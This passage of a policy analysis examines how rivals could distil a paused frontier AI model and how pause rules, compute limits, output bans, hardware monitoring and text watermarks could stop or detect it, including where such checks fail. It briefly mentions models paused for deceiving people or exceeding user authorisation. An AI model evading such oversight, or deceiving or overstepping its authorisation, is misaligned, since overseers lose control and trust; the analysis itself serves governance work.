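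A release delay has a different effect because the leader keeps training. If American developers held each new model for an extra six months, the models their rivals learn from would be six months older, and the gap between the Chinese models and the best internal American ones could grow from 6.5 to 12.5 months. It couldn't grow much further, because the followers would be 13 months behind even without any models to learn from. Anthropic's September report gives some evidence that withholding a model helps prevent distillation. The company saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public.

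A release delay does not slow the development of the most capable models, and ChinaTalk accepts that it isn't a way of pacing AI. For example, a delay wouldn't address a model that attacks systems from inside its developer's own research cluster. A developer could both pause training and withhold the model, which would allow time for safety work without letting rivals train on its outputs.

### How long an unchanged teacher stays useful

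Developers that distil prefer new models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In February, Lambert expected Claude Opus 4.6's advantage in agent work to fade over the next few months as other models caught up.

Older models remain useful to other developers even after better ones are available. Alibaba was still collecting reasoning from Opus 4.6 between May and July, according to Anthropic, and Zhipu later chose the same model as a grader partly because its safeguards were weaker. A model that no longer writes the best answers may still be good enough to grade work or clean data. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers can target specific skills through their choice of prompts. They could therefore return to the same model for each new skill they needed.

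Collecting the data takes very little time. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens. Under Lambert's assumptions, that is between 160,000 and 400,000 exchanges, which Alibaba's campaign could have collected in one to three hours at its peak rate. Using the data takes much longer, because the rival has to select it, train on it and do its own reinforcement learning. A rival could therefore collect most of what it needed from a paused model in the first days of a pause, then spend months learning from that data even if the developer withdrew the model.

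### Restricting access

American developers have made their models harder to distil. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for suspicious patterns, blocks requests it links to distillation and can require customers to prove their identity. Claude summarises its reasoning before responding, so a stolen transcript is less useful for training. Anthropic also charges for some requests that Claude refuses, which makes failed attempts expensive. OpenAI has blocked one way of extracting its models' hidden reasoning and withholds output that might reveal it. Both companies share information about distillation with other developers.

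Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, according to ChinaTalk. That estimate is hard to verify because a company can't directly count the attempts it fails to detect. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around the measures. The Hindustan Times reports that the reduction might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue.

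Even a 99% cut in exchanges with the model might leave a developer enough data for a small project. It would reduce Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day to 30,000, and at that rate a developer could collect enough data in five to 13 days for a project like the one that trained student models on R1's outputs. The cut would do more to hinder developers that want trillions of tokens across many subjects.

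Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. ChinaTalk points out that a coding agent's actions remain visible to the customer, because the agent edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer. A rival can train its own model on those actions, use the tests to see which ones worked, and improve the model further with reinforcement learning. Agentic coding was the focus of MiniMax's campaign, and it is close to the cyber skills that led OpenAI to restrict its models. Resellers also save and sell their customers' conversations, so a developer can obtain a model's answers without sending it any requests.

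RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost considerably or make the student models much worse. The prices support this. At $40 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens cost $160,000. A tenfold increase would bring this to $1.6 million, still very little for a company trying to catch up with the frontier.

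RAND suggests that governments might need broader policy tools, and IFP wants Congress and several American agencies to help the industry. The existing legal basis is weak. Toner told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all treated the campaigns as breaches of their terms of service, which makes them contract violations. Such terms are hard to enforce against a company in another country that used someone else's account.

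Lambert thinks fully restricting distillation is almost impossible while the best models are available through an API. A developer that considered the risk extreme could offer a model only inside its own products, but he doubts any leading company will give up its API soon. A pause makes it harder to afford withdrawing a model from the API, because the developer may have no newer one to sell instead.

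## Which tests and clauses would count the student as frontier training

A pause rule could count a student model as frontier training if its training run was large, its teacher was a frontier model, it became too capable, or it learned from the paused model's outputs. Each test needs a different clause, and the same student often counts under some clauses but not others. A student that summarises emails and one that hacks into banks can have the same size, teacher and training cost, so a clause based only on those features would treat them alike.

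### The size of the training run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with very strict limits on training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce three thresholds:

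| Threshold | FLOP | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run before it starts |
| Strict, for post-training | 10²³ | Ban on larger runs that train an existing model further |
| Strict | 10²⁴ | Ban on all larger training runs |

The ban starts slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a level that 50 to 100 models had passed by mid-2025. Many of those models have public weights, so the draft doesn't prohibit their use. Its post-training limit prohibits only large changes to them.

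The definitions and the article on training don't mention distillation, but they cover the student's training because a training run includes any computation that optimises a model's weights. They mostly exclude the teacher's side, since generating text with a paused model changes no weights and that computation therefore doesn't count towards the student's run. The draft is less clear about on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's outputs during training.

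That uncertainty could affect whether inspectors get involved. In the worked example, fine-tuning a student with 30 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the monitored threshold. The paused model's work on the same tokens takes another 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which brings the total to 1.16 × 10²², just above the threshold.

If only the student's training counts, a developer could use this much text before reaching each limit:

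| Student's weights | Tokens before inspectors must approve | Tokens before the ban on post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 208 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| 30 billion | 56 billion | 560 billion |
| 200 billion | 8 billion | 83 billion |

DeepSeek's largest Qwen student probably trained on about 12 billion tokens, counting repeats. A developer could fine-tune any model of up to about 140 billion weights on that many tokens without telling anyone. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At the speed the draft estimates for these chips, 16 of them could fine-tune the student in the worked example in less than three days.

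Above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors all its training data and code, and could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft names data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so the coalition's technical body could leave distillation from a paused model off that list. The body could also stop a training run if the student developed worrying capabilities.

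The main advantage of a size limit is that a developer can apply it before training begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A limit at this level also would not affect most individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The weakness is that a good teacher lets a developer achieve much more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, and they would restrict AI research to stop this. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, on-policy distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning (RL) it replaced. At a factor of three a year, progress in algorithms would take about four years to save as much:

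log 50 / log 3 ≈ 3.6 years

log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The comparison is rough because the experiment covered only one stage of training. But a developer can already get such savings with known methods, so restricting research wouldn't prevent them.

Scher and colleagues also designed their limits for a world that stops before anyone has trained a dangerous model. They say that if a model could already cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training. A paused frontier model may be such a model. Under the draft, it could keep generating text in a monitored data centre, as a permitted use of an existing model, while a student was trained on that text elsewhere.

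### The teacher's compute

A lineage rule closes this gap by taking the teacher into account. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network, with a standard method for reporting the total. His rule adds the teacher's compute to the student's. In the worked example, a student fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars would total about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

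Aguirre's rule counts the teacher's compute as well as the student's. This is consistent with having a compute limit, since part of the student's capability comes from the teacher's compute. Under the rule, a developer gains nothing by dividing its work between a large teacher and a small student, and nobody has to test the student or argue about how much it learned.

If a test adds the teacher's training compute to the student's, the result depends heavily on where the cap is. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP and the teacher had used half of that, the developer could train students freely, even if it had paused the teacher because it deceived people. If the cap were at or below the teacher's total, every student would exceed it, including one that only summarises emails. Adding up compute is a good way to stop a developer from evading a cap, but it can't separate dangerous students from harmless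 ones.

Aguirre recognises that compute is a crude proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms might eventually make compute largely irrelevant. His plan therefore has other parts, including a limit on how fast AI systems may run. This limit would slow a paused model that was writing training data, but wouldn't stop it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute to train. It also included any model distilled from such a model using more than $5 million of compute. A lineage rule with a minimum cost is attractive because it would exempt cheap products without requiring anyone to calculate a combined total.

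The $5 million threshold would have been far too high to cover most students. The Act counted only the final training run, at average cloud prices. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the student in the worked example would cost about $5,000 for 20 billion tokens and $250,000 for a trillion. The developer would have to fine-tune it on 20 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

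The definition of distillation was also narrow. It covered only supervised learning, which left out reinforcement learning with the paused model as grader. The student had to be smaller than its teacher, so a successor of the same size wouldn't qualify. It also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", which a specialized model might not have. The teacher had to qualify as a frontier model through its own compute and cost, so the clause didn't cover a student's student. The Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a rival that had spent only $6 million, on a single student, would have had none.

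The original Act's definition of deployment might have been more useful. It included a developer's own use of a frontier model, except to train or evaluate that model, and the Act prohibited deployment that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage. Using a paused model to teach another model could arguably have counted as deployment.

The current law contains neither provision. A bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that has no distillation clause and defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. The bill became law on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The National Law Review devoted a section to the distillation clause in its account of the Act, so readers of older summaries could easily think the clause still applies.

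The legislature's findings don't explain why it dropped the clause. New York most likely did so to match California, whose law has no such clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment that way, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version follows California's law on which models are covered. If the clause disappeared because lawmakers replaced the whole text, its removal is only weak evidence that they had decided distilled models were safe.

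### A ceiling on capability

A capability clause would apply to a student based on what it can do, regardless of how the developer made it. The developer would promise that, during the pause, it would stop training any student that scored above a fixed reference model on an agreed set of tests, and would not release that student.

A test of the student's capabilities comes closest to what most people want from a pause. It would allow a cheap model only if the model stayed well below the frontier. It would also apply whether the student learned from the paused model's text, grades or tasks, so a developer couldn't avoid it by changing methods.

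If the reference model were the paused model itself, a student could acquire nearly all of the skill that caused the pause. The best model on sale when the pause began is a more natural choice, but it may also be too capable. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its best model on sale was GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber skills had led the company to pause some of its work a month earlier. After a pause over cyber skills, an older model would be a better reference for hacking, while the ceiling for writing or translation could be much higher, or there could be none.

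The clause also has to specify how much inference each model gets. Comparing a student's single attempt with the reference model's best of many attempts would make the student look safer than it is.

Small tests leave a lot to chance. Suppose the reference model solves 60% of 400 tasks. If chance affects the two models' scores independently, the standard error of the difference between them is about

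√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

For a developer to show with 95% confidence that a student is no better than the reference, the student would need to score nearly six points lower. On a test with 30 problems, such as AIME with one attempt per problem, it would need to score about 21 points lower. Without a margin like this, a developer could keep retesting the student until it scored low enough.

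A more basic problem is that the developer has to train the student before anyone can test it. Aguirre warns that a company that has built a system at great expense will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that someone may leak or steal the system. Testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, would reduce these risks. But the tests would have to be frequent, because in one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments a student caught up with its teacher on competition mathematics in fewer than ten training steps.

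Capability tests also don't measure bad habits that a student inherits from its teacher. A student could score below every ceiling and still, like GPT-6.1 Astra, go beyond what its users had authorised.

### A ban on using the outputs

A developer could instead promise not to train any model on the paused model's outputs. The original RAISE Act mentioned such training in its definition of distillation, but only as one of several conditions. A rule based on this condition alone would need no threshold for compute, price or capability.

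The main advantage of a ban on collecting the paused model's outputs for training is that it applies to the step that requires the teacher. The developer knows who can run the paused model and can stop collecting its text on the day the pause begins. The ban would cover students too small for any compute limit, and it would apply before training, when nobody yet knows how capable the student will be. It also suits pauses prompted by a model's bad habits, because outputs that look harmless can still pass those habits on.

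A quota would be less disruptive than a ban, but the right number is hard to choose. The s1 project needed only 1,000 examples to improve a model greatly, and any quota large enough for ordinary product work would allow many such projects. A limit of a billion tokens would hinder a developer that wanted to clean up web pages, but would hardly affect one that wanted a small set of excellent solutions to hard problems. Permitting particular uses would work better than limiting the number of tokens.

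People post a model's answers on websites, and other developers collect those pages for pretraining, as DeepSeek did for R1's base model. Under a full ban, a developer would have to exclude every sentence a paused model had written, and could hardly use recent web text at all. The ban therefore needs to be limited to outputs that the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, came from the paused model.

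The clause also needs to define outputs broadly. It should cover the paused model's probabilities, grades and choice of documents as well as its text, and stored conversations as well as new outputs, or the developer could use whatever was left out. It should include earlier versions of the paused model, since DeepSeek's students apparently learned from an intermediate version of R1. It should also cover the outputs of students trained during the pause, or the developer could use one student to teach the next.

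New York's amended law may let regulators examine the use of a frontier model to teach a student. It requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models and regularly send the state a summary. Teaching a student is an internal use, although the law doesn't mention or prohibit it.

### Five students

The differences between the clauses are clearest when they apply to the same students. Suppose the paused model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses 200 billion weights per token, as in the worked example, and consider five models trained during the pause:

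- **A cheap product.** The developer fine-tunes an existing model with 8 billion weights on 20 billion tokens of the paused model's text, which takes about 10²¹ FLOP. The result answers routine questions from customers.
- **A successor.** The developer pretrains a new model as large as the paused one on 20 trillion tokens, many of which the paused model wrote or rewrote. This takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
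- **A hacking specialist.** The developer fine-tunes an existing model with 30 billion weights on 20 billion tokens of the paused model's security work, which takes 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- **A rival's student.** Another firm buys 20 billion tokens of the paused model's answers and uses them to fine-tune a free base model with 30 billion weights.
- **A web-trained model.** A developer pretrains a model with 30 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of web text, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some of the pages happen to contain the paused model's answers.

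The table shows which clauses would cover each model. The lineage column assumes a cap no higher than the paused model's own total, and the last column assumes a ban on known use of the outputs:

| Student | Size: MIRI's draft | Lineage: teacher's compute added | Lineage: original RAISE clause | Capability ceiling | Ban on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap product | No | Yes | No, too cheap | Probably not | Yes |
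| Successor | Yes, banned | Yes | No, not smaller | Probably | Yes |
| Hacking specialist | No | Yes | No, too cheap | Yes, if the tests include hacking | Yes |
| Rival's student | No | Yes, if the rule binds the rival | No, too cheap | Only if it is capable enough and the rule binds the rival | Only if the rule binds the rival |
| Web-trained model | Yes, banned | Yes, on a literal count | Unclear | Only if it is capable enough | No |

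The size limit treats the customer-service model and the hacking specialist alike, although the specialist is probably far more dangerous. It covers the web-trained model only because that model is large, so the draft would ban it even if the paused model had never existed.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's covers every case, so it is the surest way to prevent evasion and the most burdensome for everyone else. Applied literally, this test would count the compute of every AI system whose writing appears in the web-trained model's training data. A sensible version would need the same exception for accidental use as a ban on using outputs.

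The original RAISE clause was written specifically for distilled models, but it doesn't clearly cover any of the five. The successor is too large to be a distilled model and, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, too small to be a frontier model in its own right. The web-trained model would cost almost exactly $5 million at the assumed price, and it isn't clear that accidentally training on a few of a model's answers counts as distillation.

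Two proposals would treat narrow models more leniently. Aguirre would impose the heaviest liability on AI that combines high intelligence, autonomy and generality, and lighter liability on systems that lack one of them. Scher and colleagues want to protect AI built for particular applications. Both exceptions make sense for medical diagnosis, but neither should automatically cover a specialist model built to break into computers.

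A company's pledge cannot bind its rivals, and current laws, which can, would probably not cover the student in the table. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers under New York law if they only use other firms' models or build applications on them, including through an API. A rival that fine-tunes its own student does more than that, but it becomes a frontier developer only if a model it trains passes 10²⁶ operations.

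### Ordinary product or loophole

Many people in the industry would say that a pause should not restrict cheap distilled models. Most of them are ordinary products, and a student that performs slightly worse than its teacher doesn't advance the frontier. Blocking it may keep customers on a larger, more capable model. Even Scher and colleagues, who want to halt progress for decades if necessary, would let people keep using existing AI services and would allow exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars.

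The best argument on this side is that a narrow pause could do more good than a broad one because developers would be more likely to announce it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were voluntary. If pausing one model meant freezing a company's whole product range, the company would have a strong reason to wait longer before pausing, or to describe the next problem as too small to require a pause.

Opponents of an exemption for distilled models argue that it would leave very little of the pause in place, because the developer could keep improving its models by a method that is often cheaper than the one it stopped. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument for restricting both compute and research, since capabilities could improve through either one if only the other were limited. With a good checker, a student can also surpass its teacher's ordinary performance and then teach the next student.

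A student doesn't have to surpass its teacher to make things worse, either. Suppose a paused model succeeds at a certain attack in 5% of attempts, and a student does equally well at a fifth of the cost. A budget that pays for ten attempts with the teacher pays for 50 with the student. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

to

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

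A student model's low price can't be the whole test, because it makes the model a good product but also makes a dangerous skill easier to use at scale.

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the pause is for. If a developer pauses to repair a network, as OpenAI partly did in September, a small student that only writes text is probably irrelevant. If it pauses because a model is too good at hacking, a student that learns hacking defeats the purpose, whatever it costs to train. In a general halt to AI progress, even a harmless student could matter if the methods used to make it also helped with stronger models. It is therefore hard to defend exempting all distilled models, or banning them all during a long pause over one narrow skill.

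### Combining the clauses

The best combination is a ban on using the paused model's outputs, with an exception for students that pass tests related to the reason for the pause. The ban applies before training, which makes up for the main weakness of capability tests. The tests let harmless students through, which makes up for the main weakness of the ban. A developer could write it like this:

> During the pause, we will not train any model on outputs that we know or have good reason to believe came from the paused model, from its earlier versions, or from any student trained on their outputs during the pause. Outputs include text, probabilities, internal activations, scores, tasks and selections of data, whether new or stored. We may make an exception for a student if we record its purpose and training data in advance and keep it isolated until it passes our tests. The tests must show that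 the student does not exceed the reference model in the field that led to the pause and does not share the fault that led to the pause. We will test it at regular checkpoints and stop training if it fails.

Under this wording, the successor and the hacking specialist could go ahead only if they passed the tests, and the hacking specialist almost certainly wouldn't pass. The customer-service model could probably go ahead after some delay. The web-trained model would need no exception, because nobody set out to use the paused model's answers. If the developer noticed a large collection of those answers in its data, it would have to remove them.

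The phrase "during the pause" exempts students that were already on sale. Including them would make the rule harder to evade, since a developer can distil a model just before it announces a pause. But it would stop the developer from using its everyday models to clean data, and the developer may have no record of how much each of them learned from the paused model. A fairer compromise would include any student whose training began after the developer discovered the problem.

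To run the exception, someone has to choose the reference model, build the tests and keep each student isolated until testing is finished. That is hardly worth the trouble for pauses as short as OpenAI's, because a plain ban would delay some product work without doing much harm to the business. The exception becomes more valuable when a pause lasts for months and customers start to need cheaper models or fixes to old ones. It would also let the developer try to distil a safer replacement without the dangerous skill, as Lee and colleagues did on a small scale.

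A size limit is still useful as a second layer. It would cover a large new model even if its developer claimed that the paused model had contributed nothing, and a government could apply it to companies that had made no promises. The limit could be far higher than MIRI's if it were meant only to catch new frontier models. Adding the teacher's compute would then be most useful for deciding which students a regulator should ask about, and the regulator would use tests to decide whether to stop them.

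The rival's student remains the hardest case. A government could extend the ban on outputs to every company in its jurisdiction and require sellers of AI models to tell customers when a pause begins. But a rival in another country could ignore both rules unless its own government had agreed to the same ones. Until then, the developer's main protection is to limit what it sells, for example by withdrawing the paused model or blocking requests in the field that caused the pause.

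## How compliance could be checked

A developer that trains a student model on its paused model's outputs leaves evidence in its own records, on the chips it used, and in the student itself. If the pause limits the size of training runs, an inspector only needs to know how much computation took place, but if it bans using the outputs, the inspector has to show that particular outputs from the paused model were used to train a student.

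### Records inside the developer

The most direct evidence comes from ordinary company records. An inference log shows who ran the paused model and where the output went. A dataset record lists the files in a training set, and a job schedule shows which training run read that set and when. If these records are complete, an inspector can trace text from the paused model to the new model without testing either.

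The inference log alone is weak evidence, because generating training data looks like any other heavy use of a model. Suppose a commercial model serves 10 million people a day and writes 5,000 tokens for each of them. The 20 billion tokens in the worked example would then be less than ten hours of normal traffic. The company's safety team would also produce 20 billion tokens by running a million test conversations of 20,000 tokens each. Both safety testing and data generation send long lists of prompts automatically, often with several attempts at each, and save the answers, but in data generation the answers are later used to train a model.

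An embedded evaluator, an outside inspector who works inside the company, would therefore need to see much more than the paused model's log. The minimum is probably:

- every copy of the paused model's weights, including earlier versions, and every system that can run them
- the inference log for each copy, with the team and the stated purpose
- a record of who opened stored outputs, such as old conversations and test transcripts
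- the origin of every file used to train other models during the pause
- the schedule of all training runs, including small ones
- private conversations with staff

The evaluator also has to know what to look for, because some kinds of distillation put none of the paused model's writing into the training set:

| What the paused model does | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Writes answers or reasoning | The same text in the inference log and in a training set |
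| Supplies probabilities for existing text | The paused model reading a lot of text and writing almost nothing |
| Scores the student's text | The paused model running alongside the student's training |
| Grades answers or selects documents | Many very short outputs, such as numbers |
| Sets tasks | Its tasks or grading programs in the student's practice environment |

Searching for copied text takes few computing resources. At about four bytes per token, 20 billion tokens take up 80 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A program could compute short codes from passages in the log and look for the same codes in the training sets, so the evaluator wouldn't have to read customers' conversations. Confidentiality is a bigger problem for the developer, since its datasets and training methods are among its most valuable secrets.

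This search would also flag an innocent developer whose web data happened to include the paused model's answers. The dataset record can usually resolve such cases by showing whether the developer collected the text from a public website, with an address and a date, or took it straight from its own inference servers. Data bought from a vendor are harder to judge, because the developer's record may go back no further than the purchase.

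Records can also be incomplete, and people may know about work that the records don't show. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban some AI research as well as large training runs, and it would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check the research ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include whistleblower protections, and four include interviews or other human intelligence. Both measures cost little, but they work best when many people know about a project. Six people made Orca, which was trained on the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a project to train a student model may have very few potential whistleblowers.

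### What the chips can show

Inspectors who don't trust a company's records could monitor its hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: making sure monitored chips do nothing forbidden, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips. The first part matters most for a developer that has announced a pause, because everyone already knows where its main data centres are.

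Scher and colleagues would begin by determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. When many chips train one model, they keep exchanging adjustments to its weights, which produces heavy, regular traffic between them. When chips run an existing model, small groups can work on separate prompts and have less to exchange. Inspectors could look for these patterns by measuring power and network traffic from outside the chips, or by using monitoring built into them. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuous physical access, which would be expensive and intrusive. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of such measures to be sufficient, with a complete shutdown as a last resort, but they largely assume this rather than demonstrate it.

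Even a perfect test for whether chips are doing training or inference wouldn't detect distillation from a paused model. The paused model is doing inference when it writes the training data, and the new model's run may be training that the rule allows. The chips' activity doesn't reveal whether the text from the first job was the input to the second.

Rerunning part of a declared training job could provide that link. The inspector takes a copy of the student saved partway through training, trains it for a short stretch on the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the developer had trained on other data, the two should differ. Rerunning a hundredth of the fine-tuning in the worked example would take a single H100 about 25 hours. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector has to allow for small differences. The method shows which data the student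 learned from, but the inspector needs other evidence of who or what wrote that data.

A developer could also train a student at a site that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection works fairly well down to about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, which draw around 10 megawatts, and gets much worse below that. A satellite-image classifier they cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. The table compares their descriptions of smaller sites with the time each would need to generate 20 billion tokens with the paused model and fine-tune the student on them, at 40% of the chips' peak speed:

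| H100s | What is visible from outside | Time for the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of that size | 48 minutes |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 hours |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment | 3.4 days |

Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real times would be longer. Even so, a site a hundredth the size of those that satellites reliably find could probably finish the job within weeks. Power records wouldn't help much, since a container with 100 H100s uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better, but they also can't rule out that someone could hide a site with 10,000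 to 100,000 H100s.

The compute thresholds that four of the eight proposals set leave a similar gap. The lowest at which any of them requires monitoring is Scher and colleagues' 10²² FLOP, and the fine-tuning in the worked example uses less than that. *A Narrow Path*, another of the four, would also require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, apparently regardless of how much compute they use. That rule would cover the student model, but inspectors could hardly enforce it by monitoring chips.

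Hardware monitoring is unlikely to lead to accusations over a developer's web data, because it doesn't examine the data. But it could make a developer that ran a large batch of safety tests and then trained a small, unrelated model look suspicious.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

Inspectors can sometimes find evidence in the student model's behaviour. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that only someone with a secret key can detect. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), new Claude models have one because EU rules have required providers to mark AI-generated text since August 2. Several other major developers have signed the same code of practice as Anthropic and plan to use their own watermarks.

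Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe one widely studied method and an improved version of it. For every possible next token v, a formula turns the secret key and the last few tokens into a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1 that looks random. The model then writes the token with the largest value of

Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

where pᵥ is the probability the model gives to that token. Over many keys, each token still appears exactly as often as the model's probabilities require, so the watermark need not make the writing worse. To check a text, someone with the key recalculates R for each token and adds up the scores

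S = −Σₜ ln(1 − Rₜ)

In unmarked text, the average score is 1 per token. If the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, the watermark picks the one with the larger R, and the average rises to 1.5. After 400 such choices, unmarked text would score about 400, give or take 20, and marked text about 600. When the model is almost certain of the next token, the key has little influence on the choice. Anthropic says that code and factual passages therefore carry a weaker mark. This would make the watermark harder to detect in the code that matters most when a model is paused over its hacking skills.

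A student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the pattern. The key always favours the same continuations after the same few tokens, so those continuations are more common in the student's training data than they would otherwise be. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, had a Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. An ordinary watermark check on the student's writing is too weak to find the trace, so they scored hundreds of thousands of tokens. When they had only the student's text, they counted only tokens that followed word sequences found in the teacher's watermarked text.

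Their results depend on what the inspector can see. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the student had not trained on marked text:

| | With the student's weights | With only the student's text |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector has the text the teacher wrote for the student | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked data | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked data |
| Inspector has only other text from the teacher | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked data | p < 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked data |

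An embedded evaluator could have both the student's weights and the paused model's log, which would allow the most sensitive version of the test. An outsider who suspects a rival usually has neither the rival's weights nor a list of the answers it collected. Querying the student is cheap, since even the hardest case in the table needed only about 1.5 million tokens from it, or roughly 10,000 queries.

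The test can also produce false positives if the inspector counts repeated word sequences more than once. Without a correction for repeats, a student that had never seen marked text produced an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would look like overwhelming evidence that it had trained on such text. The correction made the results for such students consistent with chance.

### How often the newer test is right

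Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test for cases where the inspector can see only the student's text. It rests on their finding that marked text pushes a student's weights in a direction specific to the key, in addition to the direction in which any text on the subject would push them. The test has four steps:

1. The teacher answers a set of questions many times, once with its real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
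2. A small, unrelated model reads the answers for each key. The software calculates how that model's weights would have to change to make the answers more likely.
3. The software does the same for the suspect's answers to other questions on the subject, and removes the changes that answers from ordinary models also produce.
4. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's.

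The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) ÷ 1,000

If the real key comes first, p is 0.001. An innocent model would produce that result about once in a thousand tests.

Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 students with 24 different designs, all trained on mathematical reasoning from one teacher. The table shows how many they caught when they accepted a 0.1% rate of false alarms. The window is the number of preceding tokens the watermark uses:

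| Test | One-token window | Three-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 test | 29% | 1.3% |
| 2026 test | 79% | 45% |

Most of the student models that the new test missed had learned little mathematics. Compressing a student model didn't hide the mark as long as the model remained usable, though some kinds of further training weakened the signal in its text.

The test works only on the subject the student learned from the teacher. With a three-token window and a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 83% of one group of students when the questions resembled their training data, but only 4% when the questions were about programming. An inspector who doesn't know what a rival took from the paused model may therefore have to test many subjects. When 10% or less of the text was marked, the test did no better than chance, and about 75% had to be marked for it to catch more than nine in ten students.

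Each suspect model has to write about a million tokens, which is inexpensive. Preparing the test is harder, because the teacher has to answer 512 questions under each of 1,000 keys, more than half a million answers in all. If the teacher is paused, its developer would have to generate these answers before stopping inference or make an exception for the test.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many wrong accusations if most of the tested models complied. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 models, ten of which were trained on the paused model's outputs, and the watermark uses a three-token window. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test catches 65% of models trained on those outputs, so it would flag six or seven of the ten and about ten of the others. At 0.1%, it would flag four or five of the ten and about one of the others. A flag is a good reason to request training records, but a weak basis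 for a penalty without them.

A correct test result can also lead to a wrong accusation, because the watermark shows that a student learned from marked text but not how the developer obtained it. Sander and colleagues noted in 2024 that people hired to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT, and a developer may also download a public dataset without knowing that a model wrote much of it. Ordinary web data are less likely to cause a wrong accusation with this test, because one model's writing is unlikely to make up 10% of them. The more sensitive tests, which use the student's weights and the teacher's log, could detect much smaller amounts.

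A mark may also fail to show which of a company's models wrote the text. Anthropic says that its watermark carries no information about users, so it can't identify who collected an answer. If the company used one key for all its models, the mark also couldn't distinguish the paused model's text from that of a model still on sale. A developer could fix this by giving the paused model its own new key when the pause begins, which would also separate text written during the pause from older text. Sander and colleagues' TextSeal slows the choice of tokens by at most 0.3%, so the slowdown is no obstacle. But the EU rule applies to providers serving the European market, and a developer might not have to mark text from a model it keeps for internal use.

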